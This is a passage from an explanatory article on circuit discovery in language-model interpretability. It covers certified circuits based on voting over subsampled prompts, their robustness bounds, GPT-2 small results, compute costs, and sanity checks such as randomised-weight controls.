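The formula comes from bounding how much a few changed prompts could affect the vote. If someone replaces r prompts, a run is unaffected if it deletes all r of them, which has probability dʳ. An edge's inclusion frequency can therefore fall by at most 1 − dʳ. An edge that starts above τ will remain in more than half of the runs if τ − (1 − dʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.9 and d = 0.95, r is 9. Nine changed prompts could lower the frequency by at most 37 percentage points, from 90% to 53%.

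This argument guarantees only that most runs will still select the edge. In its theorem, the paper makes the stronger claim that the edge will still be certified, which requires a frequency above τ. In the example, changing one prompt could lower an edge's frequency from 91% to 86%, and the procedure would then abstain and leave the edge out. An edge just below the threshold could also rise above it. A single edit could therefore change the certified circuit, although most runs would still select any edge that had been certified.

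A guarantee for the circuit itself would have to be weaker. Even an edge that appeared in every run would be guaranteed to stay in more than 90% of runs only if at most two prompts changed when d = 0.95, or at most ten when d = 0.99.

Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG as the underlying method and 100 prompts per task for discovery. The table gives the smallest share of edges at which each method reached 100% accuracy on new prompts. IOI-Hard is a variant of IOI with longer prompts.

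| Task | EAP-IG | Certified circuit | Prompt changes covered | Average prompts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% | 9 | 5 |
| IOI-Hard | 20% | 12.5% | 42 | 1 |
| Greater-than | 4% | 1.0% | 50 | 1 |

The certified circuits are much smaller with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that many of the edges they leave out weren't needed. However, the researchers tried nine combinations of τ and d and reported the best one for each task, an advantage plain EAP-IG didn't have. Their main comparison of overlap between circuits also uses image classifiers, not language models, where certified circuits usually overlapped more when the researchers repeated discovery on a different set of images.

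The last column of the table shows how a guarantee can cover changes to half of a dataset. With d = 0.99, a run keeps one of the 100 prompts on average. An edge that appears in 90% of such runs is important on nearly every individual prompt, so replacing half the prompts would still leave it with a small majority. An edge that is very important on 60% of prompts would usually fail this test, although it might rank near the top in an ordinary average.

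At this deletion rate, about 37% of runs would have no prompts left. If those runs returned an empty circuit, no edge could appear in more than 63% of runs, and nothing would be certified, so the software must handle empty samples in another way. If it draws a new sample or always keeps at least one prompt, it departs from the deletion scheme in the proof, and the stated number of changes may not be exact.

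The computing time depends on the underlying method. For an image model whose scores could be stored and reused, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with one second for a single run. ACDC can't reuse stored scores because each decision depends on earlier deletions. At the average rate in Makou and colleagues' study, 1,000 ACDC runs would take almost 10,000 GPU-hours, although smaller samples of prompts would reduce this.

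Two other formal guarantees concern a circuit's faithfulness, not whether another run would return the same circuit. Anani and colleagues describe work by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan that certifies how faithful a fixed circuit remains when its inputs change slightly. The method relies on exact verification, which has so far restricted it to small image models. The ICML abstract of *CIRCUS* mentions a proof that circuits that retain less influence are less faithful.

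### Stable but wrong circuits

The program mentioned earlier that returns the same edges for every task would pass any vote and satisfy the guarantee of *Certified Circuits* for any number of changed prompts. Real methods can have a milder form of this problem, repeatedly selecting edges that have large activations or matter for almost any prediction. Voting removes random mistakes but keeps these systematic ones, which makes the errors more consistent.

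The basic safeguard is to test a circuit's faithfulness on new prompts, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* does for CEAP. This test would expose a program that returned the same circuit for every task, unless that circuit was large enough to perform them all. It is worse at detecting a few dozen irrelevant edges in an otherwise working circuit, since they may have little effect on the output.

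In Makou and colleagues' main experiment, each of the 75 ACDC circuits was more accurate than all 100 random circuits of the same size generated for comparison with it. This shows that not just any set of that many edges would work, but the test is easy to pass. The random edges did not have to form connected paths, so many of them probably carried no useful information to the output.

A stronger control is to run the method on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which common statistical methods appeared to detect activity in a dead fish. For circuit discovery, a researcher could randomize the weights in a copy of GPT-2 small and repeat the whole procedure with the same prompts and edge budget.

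The randomised model might well produce stable circuits. Its weights are fixed, so each edge still has a definite average score, and with enough prompts the top 200 edges will stabilise. That would show that high overlap between runs isn't evidence of a learned mechanism. Comparing the trained model's circuits with those of several randomised copies would be more informative. Edges that rank highly in all of them probably reflect the architecture or the scoring rule. Normalised faithfulness would be of little use here, because its divisor would be close to zero for a randomised model.

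Researchers can run a similar check on the trained model by changing a word that shouldn't matter. In the IOI prompt, they could replace "store" with "park" instead of replacing the second "John". The model's preference for "Mary" should barely change, but a method with a budget of 200 edges will still return 200. Edges that appear both in this circuit and in the one found by replacing "John" may respond to any change in the prompt rather than to the repeated name specifically.

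These controls can show that an edge is suspect, but an edge that passes them could still be wrong. Counting false and missing edges directly requires a model with a known mechanism, such as the transformers with hand-set weights that Shi and colleagues used. Researchers could build two interchangeable routes into such a model, apply each remedy, and check whether the voted or certified circuit keeps both routes, one or neither.
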